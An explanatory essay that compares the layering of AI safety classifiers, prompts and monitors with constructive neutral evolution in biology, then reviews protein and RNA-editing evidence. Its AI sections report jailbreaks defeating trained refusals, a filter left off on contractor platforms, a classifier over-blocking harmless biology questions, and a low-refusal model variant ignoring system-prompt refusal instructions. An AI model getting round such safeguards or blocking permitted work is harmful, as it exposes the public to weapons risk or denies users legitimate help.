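# Can AI systems and their safety layers become irreversibly complex?

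## What makes an added component load-bearing?

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and the instructions, tools, filters and monitors that developers put around it. Developers also train further behaviours into the model after the main training. They usually add these parts one at a time, and may later be afraid to remove a part they once considered optional. A similar pattern occurs in biology through constructive neutral evolution (CNE), in which organisms acquire components they don't need and become unable to survive without them, with no gain in function. If AI systems develop in the same way, their safety layers (the parts that prevent or catch harmful behaviour) could become steadily harder to undo.

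In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with new classifiers, small AI models that read the main model's inputs and outputs. They blocked material useful for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 was capable enough to need them. It wanted to develop and test the protections before they became necessary, and it wrote that it "may remove or adjust" them if the model turned out to fall below the danger threshold. By its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic required the same protections for every model at least as capable as Opus 4. Widely known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) could defeat the trained refusals of most models, and the company judged that the threat would be very significant without the classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*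 (August 2026) reports that tests of the newer Claude Fable 5 had indicated that it could give a malicious actor help available nowhere else. The filter was also blocking many harmless questions about biology. Switching it off was no longer an option, so the company spent several weeks narrowing it.

So a precaution became a fixture in about fifteen months. It is harder to say whether anything in the system came to depend on it, and to find out we need to look more closely at what such a system contains.

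### The parts of an AI stack

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The term "AI stack" refers to the deployed model together with its training layers, prompts, tools, filters and monitors.

The bottom layer is the pretrained model, a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of text. This training sets the network's parameters (a very large set of numbers, also called weights) and gives the model most of its knowledge, including the dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how the network behaves, for example by teaching it to refuse requests for help with weapons. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) classes fine-tuning as a process rather than a component, because it alters the existing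 parameters without adding a separate piece. The exception is an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers train and attach to an unchanged base model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can remove alignment as well as add it, so anyone who holds the weights can undo the alignment.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. It is ordinary text and contains no parameters. The harness, also called scaffolding, is the software around the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists its parts as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails. A model by itself only emits text, some of which may be a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request, returns the result and calls the model again. Because the model keeps no record of the conversation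 between calls, the harness must resend the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions with each call.

Classifiers label inputs or outputs, for example as harmful, and other software acts on the label. When a classifier flags a biology question sent to Fable 5, the system passes the question to a less capable model. Monitors look for problems but don't have to block anything. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists several places to put them: on the hardware, on the model's internal computations, on the reasoning steps it writes before answering, and on its outputs. A monitor that works offline, after the answer has been sent, can be slower and more thorough than a classifier that has to run in real time.

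*FALC* (2026), a life-cycle model for forensic investigators of AI systems, groups the software around a model by whether it runs before the model, after it or independently of it. The order matters because a component that runs late can mask faults in everything upstream, which means it hides the harm they would cause. An output filter, for example, stops a dangerous answer whether the fault lay in the pretraining, the fine-tuning or the system prompt, so a developer who looks only at what reaches the user will not see the fault.

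### Removal as the test

A component is load-bearing if removing it makes the system fail a standard it now meets. Ablation tests this by removing the component, leaving everything else alone and measuring what changes. Walsh (2026), in *Neutrally Evolving Interlocking Complexity in the Quandary Den*, applied this method to a simulation in which teams of game characters evolve. A character's contribution is the team's score minus its score without that character, and Walsh counts the character as essential if this is positive.

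Safety engineering usually also has a pass mark. A component c is load-bearing when the system passes with it and fails without it. In symbols, this means S(T) ≥ m and S(T − c) < m, where S(T) is the score of the whole system, S(T − c) is its score without c, and m is the pass mark. If removing a filter lowers a safety score from 95 to 91, the filter contributes to the score but is not load-bearing at a pass mark of 90. At a pass mark of 93 it is load-bearing, even though the system is the same.

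Anthropic accidentally ablated its weapons classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026, when they did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used a model to search every human turn for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

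The filter, then, made no difference to the harm detected, but it did matter for acceptable risk, since Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". Acceptable risk is the more relevant standard for a safety layer of this kind, because a catastrophe that needs only one successful attacker can be too likely to accept even if it doesn't occur in 133 million exchanges.

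Whether a component is load-bearing also depends on who uses the system. Anthropic lifts the classifiers for some vetted users, through up to 10,000 exemptions at a life sciences company and a product for US government staff with security clearances. Vetting provides some of the protection that the classifiers otherwise would. Nothing else provides it for anonymous members of the public, so the classifiers have to stay for them. Which parts of a harness are load-bearing similarly depends on the model and the task, as an Anthropic engineer found when trying to identify them in a coding harness.

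### The two-date test

A component has become load-bearing only if removing it was harmless at first and is harmful later. In the notation above, S(T − c) is at or above m at the early date and below m at the later one, while the complete system passes at both dates. An ablation today can't establish irreversible complexity by itself, because irreversible complexity is a claim about history and the ablation shows only that a part is needed now, not whether it was always needed.

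*Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) uses a clock to illustrate how an added component becomes load-bearing. Someone adds a gear with its own power source to a working clock. At first, the clock keeps time with or without it. Then the central gear loses its power, and the new gear drives the rest. Removing the new gear would now stop the clock, even though the clock keeps time no better than it did before the gear was added.

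The comparison is fair only if the pass mark and the conditions of use are the same on both dates. Otherwise, a stricter regulator or cleverer attackers could make a part necessary without any new dependence inside the system.

Anthropic's filter does not clearly pass this test. Nobody showed that leaving it off would have been harmless in May 2025, and the evidence was mixed. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet. The ratio was 2.53, a little under the company's threshold of 2.8. But specialists who questioned the model over three days found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, and in February 2026 Anthropic still reported significant uncertainty about how much risk Opus 4 posed. At the later date, the filter was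 protecting a different and more capable model, so a greater hazard can explain the greater need for it.

### Four reasons why a part stays

Parts persist for different reasons, and only one of them matches the biological theory.

| Why the part stays | Removal at the early date | Removal at the late date | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was needed from the start | Harmful | Harmful | Nothing |
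| What it covers has decayed | Harmless | Harmful | The covered part got worse |
| Other things were built on it | Harmless | Harmful | New parts came to rely on it |
| Nobody knows whether it is needed | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing that anyone has established |

Fable 5's biology filter belongs in the top row. Anthropic released the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it already had dangerous abilities at launch. A part like this may be burdensome and irritating, but its presence doesn't need an evolutionary explanation.

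In constructive neutral evolution (CNE), an added part becomes necessary because it allows an older part to decay. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* describes a cell in which a new part happens to duplicate some of the activity of an old one. Mutations then damage the old part, and the organism keeps the new part because of that damage, even though its fitness has not increased. The same could happen in an AI system if a developer put an output filter in front of a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests. Later fine-tuning could weaken the refusals without anyone noticing, because the filter catches the answers and the team tests only the complete system. After a year, the developer could no longer remove the filter safely. Testing the model without the filter would reveal the decay, because it would score lower than it did before the filter was added. The published history of Anthropic's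 classifiers contains no such finding. Most models were already vulnerable to jailbreaks, so weak refusals today are not by themselves a sign of decay.

An added component can also become load-bearing because other things come to depend on it, even if the part it covers hasn't weakened. Anthropic's decision to offer Fable 5 to the public depended on the broad classifier, since the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Smaller technical dependencies accumulate too. On the contractor platforms, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. To remove a component like this, a team has to move its dependencies elsewhere, rather than repair the part underneath as it would if that part had decayed.

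Uncertainty about whether a component is needed can make it as hard to remove as one the system depends on. Anthropic reserves its expensive human trials for models below the frontier, where the result might justify lighter protection. A model that matches or exceeds Opus 4 on automated tests gets the full set of protections without a trial. This policy is sensible when mistakes could be catastrophic, but some filters may remain on models that never needed them. A good enough test could allow those filters to be removed, since the models don't depend on them.

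### Reversal cost

Developers can change any part of a stack, so very little in it is strictly irreversible. But components differ in how much time, money and risk are involved in removing them and restoring what had come to depend on them.

A system prompt is among the easiest components to change. Someone can delete a line and restore it the same afternoon. The main expense is the temporary loss of a discount. Providers charge less for a prompt they have already processed and stored (Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price), and an edited prompt doesn't get that discount until the new version has been stored.

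Changing a classifier takes longer. To narrow Fable 5's classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught what it should. The retrained classifier cut biology-related blocks by about 85%.

Trained behaviour is harder to remove cleanly because it is not a separate part of the model. For safety testing, Anthropic further trains versions of its models so that they seldom refuse. The Claude Opus 4.6 version also judged other models' cooperation with harmful requests more leniently, hallucinated slightly more, and rarely refused even when the system prompt told it to. Most of these changes were mild, but the last one disabled a separate safety layer, the refusal instructions in the system prompt. If unwanted behaviour comes from pretraining and further training cannot remove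 it, the developer may have to train a new model.

Removing a part can be easy and still have serious consequences. A single flag disabled the weapons classifiers on the contractor platforms, but disabling them on the public service would expose the company to a risk it considers unacceptable.

### Parts present and parts required

Complexity can mean the number of parts a system contains or the number it needs to function, and the two are easy to confuse. Walsh tracks both in the simulation, as total genes and essential genes, and notes that many copies of one gene may amount to redundancy rather than complexity. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (Catherall-Ostler and Dixit, 2025) uses a measure similar to the second, the number of interactions between components that a system needs to work properly.

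If a system prompt grows from ten rules to sixty, but any fifty could be removed without loss, it still needs only ten rules to function. CNE is a theory about growth in the number of parts a system needs, so a long list of filters and prompts is weak evidence for it. Removing parts one at a time can also undercount the parts needed. If two filters each catch every dangerous answer, removing either one changes nothing, so both look dispensable, but the system fails when both are gone.

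### The biological terms

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a molecule, usually a protein, and proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. A mutation is a change in the DNA, which may damage a protein, improve it or make no difference. Whether a new variant of a gene becomes common depends partly on luck. Genetic drift is change in how common a variant is due to chance. It is strongest in small populations, where, as Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues explain, even slightly harmful variants can spread to every member. Purifying selection counters drift by removing harmful variants, because their carriers leave fewer offspring. *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics* gives essential genes as perhaps the simplest example, since an organism that loses one dies and the gene therefore persists. Survival and reproduction are thus the equivalent of the pass mark. Purifying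 selection protects whatever an organism needs now, including a part that its ancestors could have lost without harm.

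## How can a harmless addition become indispensable in biology?

In 1918 the American geneticist H. J. Muller explained how organisms come to need features that their ancestors lived without. He wrote that thousands of mutations had built up each organism like a complicated machine. Many features that were "originally merely an asset finally became necessary", he argued, because other necessary features later changed and came to depend on them.

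Theobald (2006), in *The Mullerian Two-Step*, describes the process as adding a part and then making it necessary. His example is a bridge that starts as three stones lying side by side. A builder lays a flat stone across the top and then removes the middle stone, which makes the flat one necessary, like the extra gear in the clock. Theobald was answering Michael Behe, who argued that gradual evolution cannot directly produce an "irreducibly complex" system, meaning one that stops working when it loses any part. The finished bridge fits Behe's definition, even though it was built in steps and worked at every stage.

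In a longer extract from Muller's 1918 paper in the Talk.Origins Archive, each new mutation derives its survival value from its effect on the existing system, so each part was an improvement when it arrived rather than a neutral addition. By 1939 he allowed that a new feature might become established "with or without the aid of selection". Later biologists gave a reason to expect dependence to keep growing even when the organism gains nothing from it.

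One source of the later theory was Syozo Osawa and Thomas Jukes's model of changes in the genetic code. Cells read genes in three-letter units called codons, and each codon needs a matching transfer RNA (tRNA), a molecule that brings the right building block for the protein. Osawa and Jukes considered a codon that had dropped out of use along with its tRNA. If a suitable tRNA reappears by chance, it has no function at first, and the cell could safely lose it again. But while the tRNA is present, mutations can bring the codon back into genes, and after that the cell can no longer safely lose the tRNA.

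In 1993 Patrick Covello and Michael Gray, at Dalhousie University in Canada, used similar reasoning to explain a strange process called RNA editing. *Higher level constructive neutral evolution* (Brunet, 2022) credits them with the first explanation of this type. *On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution* (Stoltzfus, 1999) developed their explanation into a general theory and named it. The paper also added a bias in the available mutations, missing from the 1993 model, that would push the process in one direction. *Irremediable complexity?* (Gray, Lukeš and colleagues, 2010) then brought the theory to a wider readership in the journal *Science*. Its title echoes Behe's phrase, but "irremediable" describes complexity that evolution can produce and is unlikely to undo.

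### The mechanism in two proteins

Suppose protein A does a job the cell needs, and protein B, which has a different job, happens to stick to A. Such accidental contacts are common because the inside of a cell is crowded and many molecules have roughly complementary shapes. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit cite estimates that as many as 20% of the interactions between human proteins may have no effect on fitness. The cell may well need B for B's own job, but at this stage it could do without the contact between B and A.

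A mutation now damages A so that it can no longer hold its working shape on its own. In a cell without B, the mutation would be harmful, and purifying selection would remove it. But B is already attached and happens to hold A in that shape, so the mutation doesn't affect the organism's survival.

Genetic drift then determines what happens to the mutation. It begins in one individual and will probably disappear by chance, but occasionally a mutation spreads to the whole population, which is called fixation. The masking doesn't have to be perfect for fixation to occur. According to *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, a mutation behaves as if it were neutral when |s| < 1/Nₑ, where s is the proportional change in the number of offspring and Nₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of breeding individuals that mate at random. The estimate of Nₑ for humans is about 10,000, so drift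 would largely determine whether a mutation spreads if it reduces its carriers' number of offspring by less than one in 10,000.

After fixation, no individual has the old, self-sufficient version of A. Any mutation that separates B from A exposes the fault in A, so purifying selection removes that mutation. The cell does the same job as well as before, but now needs two proteins to do it. The cell has gained no parts in the process. Brunet points out that the total number of parts can even fall, if the masked component decays completely, while a larger share of the remaining parts becomes necessary.

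In CNE, the remedy is already present when the fault appears, so the organism never passes through a stage of serious disadvantage. The usual explanation for an arrangement like this puts the fault first, which means the population would have to survive with a damaged A until a helpful change in B came along. This is still possible, because, as Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues note, a harmful mutation can spread if it lies close to a beneficial one on the same DNA or if a temporary change in the environment hides its effects.

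### Three conditions

CNE requires masking to exist before the fault does, so biologists call it presuppression. Stoltzfus uses the broader term "excess capacity" for an ability that an organism could lose without selection opposing the loss. The masking component may have evolved because it was useful. Critics such as Speijer have suggested plausible benefits that could explain how a masking system originated, but Brunet replies that CNE concerns what happens afterwards, when other components come to depend on the system without any benefit to the organism.

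There must also be conditionally neutral mutations, which are harmless with the masking component and harmful without it. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit cite an estimate that 90% of single amino acid changes in protein evolution are neutral only in certain genetic contexts. That estimate covers all kinds of genetic context, not just the presence of a masking protein.

These two conditions are enough for a dependence to arise once. For dependence to accumulate, steps towards more dependence must also be much more likely than steps back, which makes the process a ratchet. Stoltzfus distinguishes two sources of this bias. One is the chemistry of mutation, as the enzymes that copy DNA typically delete single letters several times more often than they insert them. The other, which he considers much more important, is that there are usually many more ways to disrupt an arrangement than to restore it.

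He gives an example from ciliates, single-celled organisms that keep a reserve copy of their genes in one nucleus and a working copy in another. In some ciliates the reserve genes are in scrambled pieces, and the cell puts the pieces in order when it makes the working copy. A gene in eight pieces has one correct arrangement and 5,160,959 scrambled ones, counting both the order and the direction of the pieces. A single reversal of a stretch of DNA can turn the correct arrangement into any of 35 scrambled ones. As long as the cell can unscramble the result, further mutations are much more likely to produce another scrambled arrangement than the original.

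If the bias ran the other way, we would expect the same forces to make a system simpler. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit call this reductive neutral evolution.

### CYT-18 and the introns of a fungus

When a cell copies a gene into RNA, the copy often contains stretches called introns, which the cell has to cut out before it can use the message. Some introns fold into a shape that lets them cut themselves out, which is called self-splicing. The bread mould *Neurospora crassa* has introns of this type in its mitochondria, the compartments that supply a cell's energy and have their own DNA, but several of them have lost the ability to splice themselves and need a protein called CYT-18. CYT-18 mainly attaches the amino acid tyrosine to its tRNA, and the mould needs it for making proteins whether or not it helps with introns.

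In 1990 Alan Lambowitz and Philip Perlman proposed that introns arriving in the mitochondria would stick to various proteins that bind RNA. If one of these proteins happened to stabilise an intron's shape, the intron could lose some of its own stability and still get spliced. Here the intron is component A and the binding protein, CYT-18, is component B. Paukstelis and Lambowitz later reversed the order, describing the binding as compensation for defects the introns already had. In *How a Neutral Evolutionary Ratchet Can Build Cellular Complexity* (2011), Lukeš, Archibald and colleagues objected that introns with such defects would have been at a serious disadvantage and were unlikely to spread before something masked the damage.

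Laboratory evidence supports the idea that binding came first. Lamech, Mallam and Lambowitz (2014), in *Evolution of RNA-Protein Interactions*, studied the equivalent protein from baker's yeast, whose lineage split from that of *Neurospora* before the protein acquired its splicing role. The yeast protein doesn't help with splicing, but one end of it binds RNA non-specifically, including intron RNA. The ancestor of CYT-18 may therefore have bound introns before any intron needed it.

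But a protein can bind an intron without helping it splice. When Lamech and colleagues replaced the corresponding end of CYT-18 with the yeast version, the hybrid could still attach tyrosine to tRNA but could not splice introns. Unlike its non-splicing relatives, CYT-18 also has a surface that specifically recognises introns. The first accidental contact may have masked only mild defects, and Lamech and colleagues suggest that later beneficial mutations in both partners made splicing more efficient and more dependent on the protein. On this account, the partnership began neutrally and selection then improved it.

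Other proteins can rescue introns without having evolved to do so. Stoltzfus cites experiments in which several proteins from the bacterium *E. coli* helped a virus's introns splice in a test tube, although *E. coli* strains generally have no introns of that type. Yeast, like *Neurospora*, has a tRNA-charging enzyme that helps with splicing, though it is a different enzyme. *Localization and RNA Binding of Mitochondrial Aminoacyl tRNA Synthetases* reports that the human and tuberculosis-bacterium versions of the yeast enzyme can restore splicing in yeast mutants.

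Stoltzfus proposes a similar history for the spliceosome, the much larger assembly that removes introns from genes in the cell nucleus. It contains five small RNAs and at least several dozen proteins, and it probably descends from introns that spliced themselves. If selection had favored the proteins because they sped up splicing, the spliceosome should be faster than its simpler relatives, but the measurements available in 1999 suggested it was slower.

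### RNA editing in trypanosomes

*Trypanosoma brucei*, the single-celled parasite that causes sleeping sickness, provides a more extreme example. Many of its mitochondrial genes lack letters needed to encode a working protein. The cell copies the defective gene into RNA, then edits the copy by inserting or deleting the letter U (the RNA equivalent of the DNA letter T) at particular positions. The resulting proteins are ordinary, and related organisms make equivalent ones without editing.

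Short molecules called guide RNAs determine where the edits go. One part of a guide pairs with the message and holds it in place, while another part acts as a template for the missing letters. Lukeš and colleagues count more than 1,000 guide RNAs in *T. brucei*, which direct 2,965 insertions and 318 deletions. More than 70 proteins carry out the edits.

The guides must also have come before the deletions they correct. A guide gene originates as a copy of part of the gene whose message it will later correct. If the original had already lost a T, the copy would lack it too and could not be used to restore it. While the guide was present, deleting a T from the gene did no harm, because the cell restored the missing letter in the RNA. Once the deletion had spread through the population by drift, losing the guide would have ruined the protein.

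A typical guide can direct editing at one or two dozen positions, so further deletions are more likely than a return to the original gene. Suppose a guide covers n sites, one of which already needs editing, and deletions are r times as common as insertions. Only an insertion at that site would make the guide unnecessary, while a deletion at any of the other n − 1 sites would make the gene more dependent on it. Stoltzfus concludes that the gene is r(n − 1) times as likely to become more dependent on the guide as to stop needing it. With 12 sites and four deletions for every insertion, it is 44 times as likely.

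Biologists have suggested many benefits that might explain the editing system instead, such as regulating which proteins the parasite makes or defending it against viruses. Lukeš and colleagues reply that the parasite edits messages even at stages of its life when it doesn't need them, and that nobody knows of any viruses in this group of organisms. The editing system keeps working even in mutants that have lost all their mitochondrial DNA and so have nothing left to edit. These observations count against particular benefits but don't rule out every possible one.

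The neutral account also has a gap, because it assumes that enzymes capable of editing were already present. Cells commonly have enzymes that cut RNA, add U's to it and join the pieces. Stoltzfus suggests that some of these were already working together on another task, but he concedes that this part of the history is hard to settle because it happened only once.

### A toy calculation

Any individual mutation can still reverse, but the ratchet works because a complete return to independence requires many reversals, and new faults keep appearing in the meantime. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be.

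Suppose protein A can work without B only if each of 20 sites in A's gene holds the right letter. Each site can hold any of four letters, only one of which is right. Every change from one letter to another is equally likely, and B completely masks any fault at these sites. At first all 20 sites are correct, so A doesn't need B.

Now one site changes to a wrong letter, so A depends on B. Each of the 19 correct sites can change in three ways, all of them harmful without B, so 57 possible mutations would add a second fault. Only one mutation would repair the first fault, and the other two at that site would replace one wrong letter with another. The next mutation is therefore 57 times as likely to increase the dependence as to end it.

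The odds become more even as faults accumulate, because there are fewer correct sites left to damage and more wrong ones to repair. With 5 correct sites and 15 wrong ones, 15 possible mutations would cause a new fault and 15 would repair an old one. At this equilibrium, each site has a one-in-four chance of being correct. The chance that all 20 are correct, so that the cell could lose B's contact with A without harm, is (1/4)²⁰, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. Stoltzfus's formula for a message that needs no editing, (r + 1)⁻ⁿ, gives the same result when r is 3 and n is 20.

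The result depends heavily on the number of sites:

| Masked sites | Chance that A can do without B at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 20 | About 1 in 1.1 trillion |

There is hardly any ratchet when only one site is edited. Marsupials edit one letter in one of their mitochondrial tRNAs, and Catherall-Ostler and Dixit mention this as a possible case of constructive neutral evolution (CNE) that stopped after one step.

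The calculation shows where the system ends up but not how long it takes to get there, which could be a very long time if mutations are rare. It also assumes that B can mask any number of faults without any loss of fitness. If the masking weakened as faults accumulated, purifying selection would keep some of the sites correct.

### Related theories

CNE is easy to confuse with Muller's ratchet, in which a population that reproduces without sex becomes less fit as harmful mutations build up. Chance can eliminate the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations, and the survivors cannot combine their undamaged genes to recreate that group. In CNE, fitness can stay the same while the number of components needed to maintain it grows.

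Lukeš and colleagues consider the division of labour between duplicated genes a special case of CNE. A mutation sometimes copies a whole gene, leaving the cell with a spare. Suppose the cell needs 100 units of a protein and each copy of the gene produces 100. Mutations could reduce each copy's output to 60 units without harm, since together they would still make 120, but the cell would then need both. Each copy has masked the decay of the other, whereas in *Neurospora* only one molecule masks the decay of the other, and the two have different functions.

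This could help explain why so many duplicates survive. Salmon and their relatives probably doubled their set of genes 50 to 100 million years ago, and both copies are still detectable for about half the genes tested. If mutations could only switch a redundant copy off completely, almost no pairs should have lasted more than a few million years. Stoltzfus and a colleague simulated mutations that reduce a gene's activity without switching it off, and found that roughly 10–30% of redundant pairs became permanent within a few million generations. A duplicate can also survive because it acquires a useful new function, but then ordinary natural selection explains why it stays.

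Daniel McShea and Robert Brandon's "zero-force evolutionary law" is a more general claim that, where there is variation and heredity, the parts of an organism tend to become more different from one another unless selection or some other force prevents it. The pickets of a new fence similarly start out alike and then weather, chip and stain in different ways. McShea and Brandon count this growing variety as an increase in complexity, even though the fence needs no more pickets than before. CNE is about growth in what a system needs, and it predicts such growth only where masking, conditionally neutral mutations and a bias towards dependence occur together. Experimenters have since demonstrated CNE in the laboratory, but this does not establish how often these conditions coincide in nature, and Stoltzfus (2012), in *Constructive neutral evolution*, left open whether CNE is common.

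## How strong is the biological and simulated evidence?

Most arguments for CNE start from a living organism and reason backwards, as the accounts of CYT-18 and RNA editing do. A more demanding test is to show that the ancestor worked without the extra part, then find the mutations that made the part necessary. Researchers can do this for some proteins. They compare the versions found in many living species, calculate the most probable sequence of their common ancestor, and synthesise a gene that encodes it. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues consider this direct approach the "gold standard" for testing claims of CNE.

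### A proton pump rebuilt from its ancestors

Animals, plants and fungi have a pump called the V-ATPase, which acidifies compartments inside their cells. Part of the pump is a ring of proteins that rotates as it moves protons across a membrane. In animals and most other organisms with a cell nucleus, the ring contains two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. The ring in fungi also contains a third kind, Vma11, and their pump fails without it.

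In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012), Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues used 139 present-day sequences to trace the origin of Vma11. An ancestral gene duplicated more than about 800 million years ago, before the last common ancestor of all fungi, and its two copies became the genes for Vma3 and Vma11. The team synthesised the protein from before the duplication and the early versions of Vma3 and Vma11 from after it, then put these proteins into baker's yeast that lacked one or more of its own ring proteins. Yeast without a working pump cannot grow in high concentrations of calcium chloride, so growth showed whether the ring worked.

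| Reconstructed protein added | Yeast lacking Vma3 | Yeast lacking Vma11 | Yeast lacking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor from before the duplication | Grows | Grows | Grows partially |
| Early Vma3 | Grows | Does not grow | Not fully restored |
| Early Vma11 | Does not grow | Grows | Not fully restored |

Yeast lacking both proteins recovered fully only when it received both early versions. When the team removed all three ring proteins, the pre-duplication ancestor and a reconstructed Vma16 were enough to restore growth, so a ring of two proteins could function in a modern fungus. This comes close to passing the two-date test, because the ring worked without a third protein at the early date but failed without it at the later one. The yeast and the growth conditions were the same in both cases, so a harsher environment cannot explain the new dependence.

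A complete ring came to need both Vma3 and Vma11 because each had lost a binding ability that the other retained. Each protein in the ring has to bind its neighbours, and the ancestor of Vma3 and Vma11 could sit on either side of Vma16. The team established this by tethering the ancestor to one side of Vma16 and then to the other. When they did the same with early versions of the two later proteins, Vma3 worked only on one side and Vma11 only on the other.

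Very few mutations were necessary. The early versions of Vma3 and Vma11 differ from their ancestor by 25 and 31 amino acids, but a single one of the Vma11 changes, introduced into the ancestor, abolished its ability to do Vma3's job. A single change from the other lineage greatly reduced its ability to do Vma11's job, though some ability remained. (Finnigan and colleagues took the ring to have six subunits, and Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues now give ten. The correction affects the number of copies of Vma3 but not the need for three kinds of protein.)

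The evidence that the change was neutral is less direct. Finnigan and colleagues found no sign that Vma11 had acquired a new function, but measuring growth on a plate can miss advantages that are large enough for selection to act on in a large population. Doolittle (2012), in *A ratchet for protein complexity*, conceded that nobody can prove there was no subtle benefit and called neutrality "the most justifiable default hypothesis". This default puts the burden of proof on those who claim a benefit, but a biologist who expects natural selection to explain most complicated structures could put it on those who claim neutrality.

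Similar changes may have happened repeatedly. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* identifies at least eight independent duplications that resemble the split between Vma3 and Vma11. The similar sequences suggest that the fungal ring was not a fluke, though they don't establish that both copies have become necessary.

Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, has a more mixed history. According to Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues, reconstructed ancestors indicate that its subunits may first have joined in pairs without any benefit. But when the pairs combined into groups of four subunits, this was useful at once because the subunits could then cooperate in binding oxygen. Drift can therefore produce one step in a protein's complexity and selection the next.

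### The hydrophobic ratchet

Many proteins work attached to another copy of themselves. In *A hydrophobic ratchet entrenches molecular complexes*, Hochberg and colleagues (2020) asked why this pairing persists when it seems to do nothing. They studied steroid receptors, proteins that control genes in response to hormones. Oestrogen receptors pair up through a large contact surface, and according to UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* (2020), they have done so for 450 million years. When the team rebuilt the ancient receptors, they could not detect that the contact surface contributed to the protein's function. But exposing this surface to water made the protein less stable and caused it to clump.

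Some amino acids dissolve easily in water, while hydrophobic ones behave more like oil. A protein usually folds with its hydrophobic amino acids on the inside, and mutations that put too many of them on the outside interfere with folding. In a protein that exists on its own, purifying selection removes those mutations. When two copies form a pair, each shields the other's contact surface from water, so the same mutations do no harm there. Mutation also tends to produce more hydrophobic amino acids than an exposed surface can tolerate. The contact surface therefore becomes steadily more hydrophobic, until the two copies can no longer separate safely.

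Hochberg and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a database of protein structures. Among hundreds of families of proteins that form complexes, most had contact surfaces that would be too hydrophobic to leave exposed on a single protein. This is some of the best evidence that a bias towards dependence operates widely. But it doesn't show why the complexes first formed or how many are useless, because the ratchet also makes useful complexes hard to separate.

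One branch of the family did lose its dependence on a partner. In the receptors for hormones such as testosterone and cortisol, the hormone-binding regions no longer pair up through the old surface. Instead, a tail on the same molecule, which the oestrogen receptors lack, covers that surface.

### Two broken copies that work together

Duplicated genes can mask each other's faults, so two identical proteins can turn into two different ones, both of which the cell needs. This can happen without any benefit to the cell only if a partner can mask many kinds of fault and one or two mutations are enough to produce a compatible pair. Otherwise the cell will usually lose the defective copy before a compatible fault appears in the other.

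In *Compensatory mutations potentiate constructive neutral evolution by gene duplication* (2024), Després, Dubé and colleagues measured how common such pairs are for Fcy1, a yeast enzyme that works as two identical copies. *Constructive neutral evolution of homodimer to heterodimer transition* (Chou, Houghton and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenters made nearly every version of Fcy1 with one amino acid changed and picked out those that no longer worked. They then mated yeast strains carrying these broken versions, so that each offspring had two different ones, and selected the offspring in which the enzyme worked again.

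At least 207 combinations of two broken proteins produced a working enzyme. In one combination, the first protein has a mutation, E64V, that disables its own active site, the part that carries out the reaction. The second has a mutation, M100W, on the surface where the two proteins meet. M100W disables the partner's active site but leaves its own protein's site intact. A pair of E64V proteins therefore has no working site, and neither does a pair of M100W proteins, because each disables the other. When an E64V protein joins an M100W protein, the M100W protein's site still works because its partner lacks the M100W mutation.

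The mixed pairs gave the yeast no advantage over the original enzyme, so the transition can be explained without one. Chou and colleagues call the result a "point of no return" because losing either gene leaves only an inactive enzyme. A mutation could still reverse, but the cell can't return to a single working gene by deleting one of the two.

The procedure selected working pairs from a large pool, so it measured how many routes to dependence exist, not how often a population would drift along one. The natural history of Fcy1 is a reason for caution, because its gene has duplicated several times but the copies have not come to depend on each other in any known yeast lineage. Chou and colleagues suggest that disadvantages not visible in the laboratory might prevent such dependence. One copy may also be lost before it evolves. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* examined the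 idea that duplication helps new genes to evolve, and found that mostly harmful mutations rapidly inactivated one of the two copies.

### When complicated solutions outnumber simple ones

Complexity can grow without masking or decay. Suppose one part can do a job, and any combination of ten useless parts can be added without harm. There are 1,024 designs, and only one has no useless parts. If a process repeatedly picks one of the ten at random, adding it if it is absent and removing it if it is present, the design will carry five useless parts on average in the long run, even though every step is easy to reverse.

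Walsh argues more generally that if parts can be added without effect, there are more solutions with n + 1 parts than with n, because every n-part solution has larger versions that include a useless extra. A random walk through all the solutions would then spend most of its time among the complicated ones. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a related argument about whole lineages, comparing their evolution to a drunkard's walk. Their complexity rises and falls at random, but it can't fall below that of the simplest possible organism, so some lineages end up very complex.

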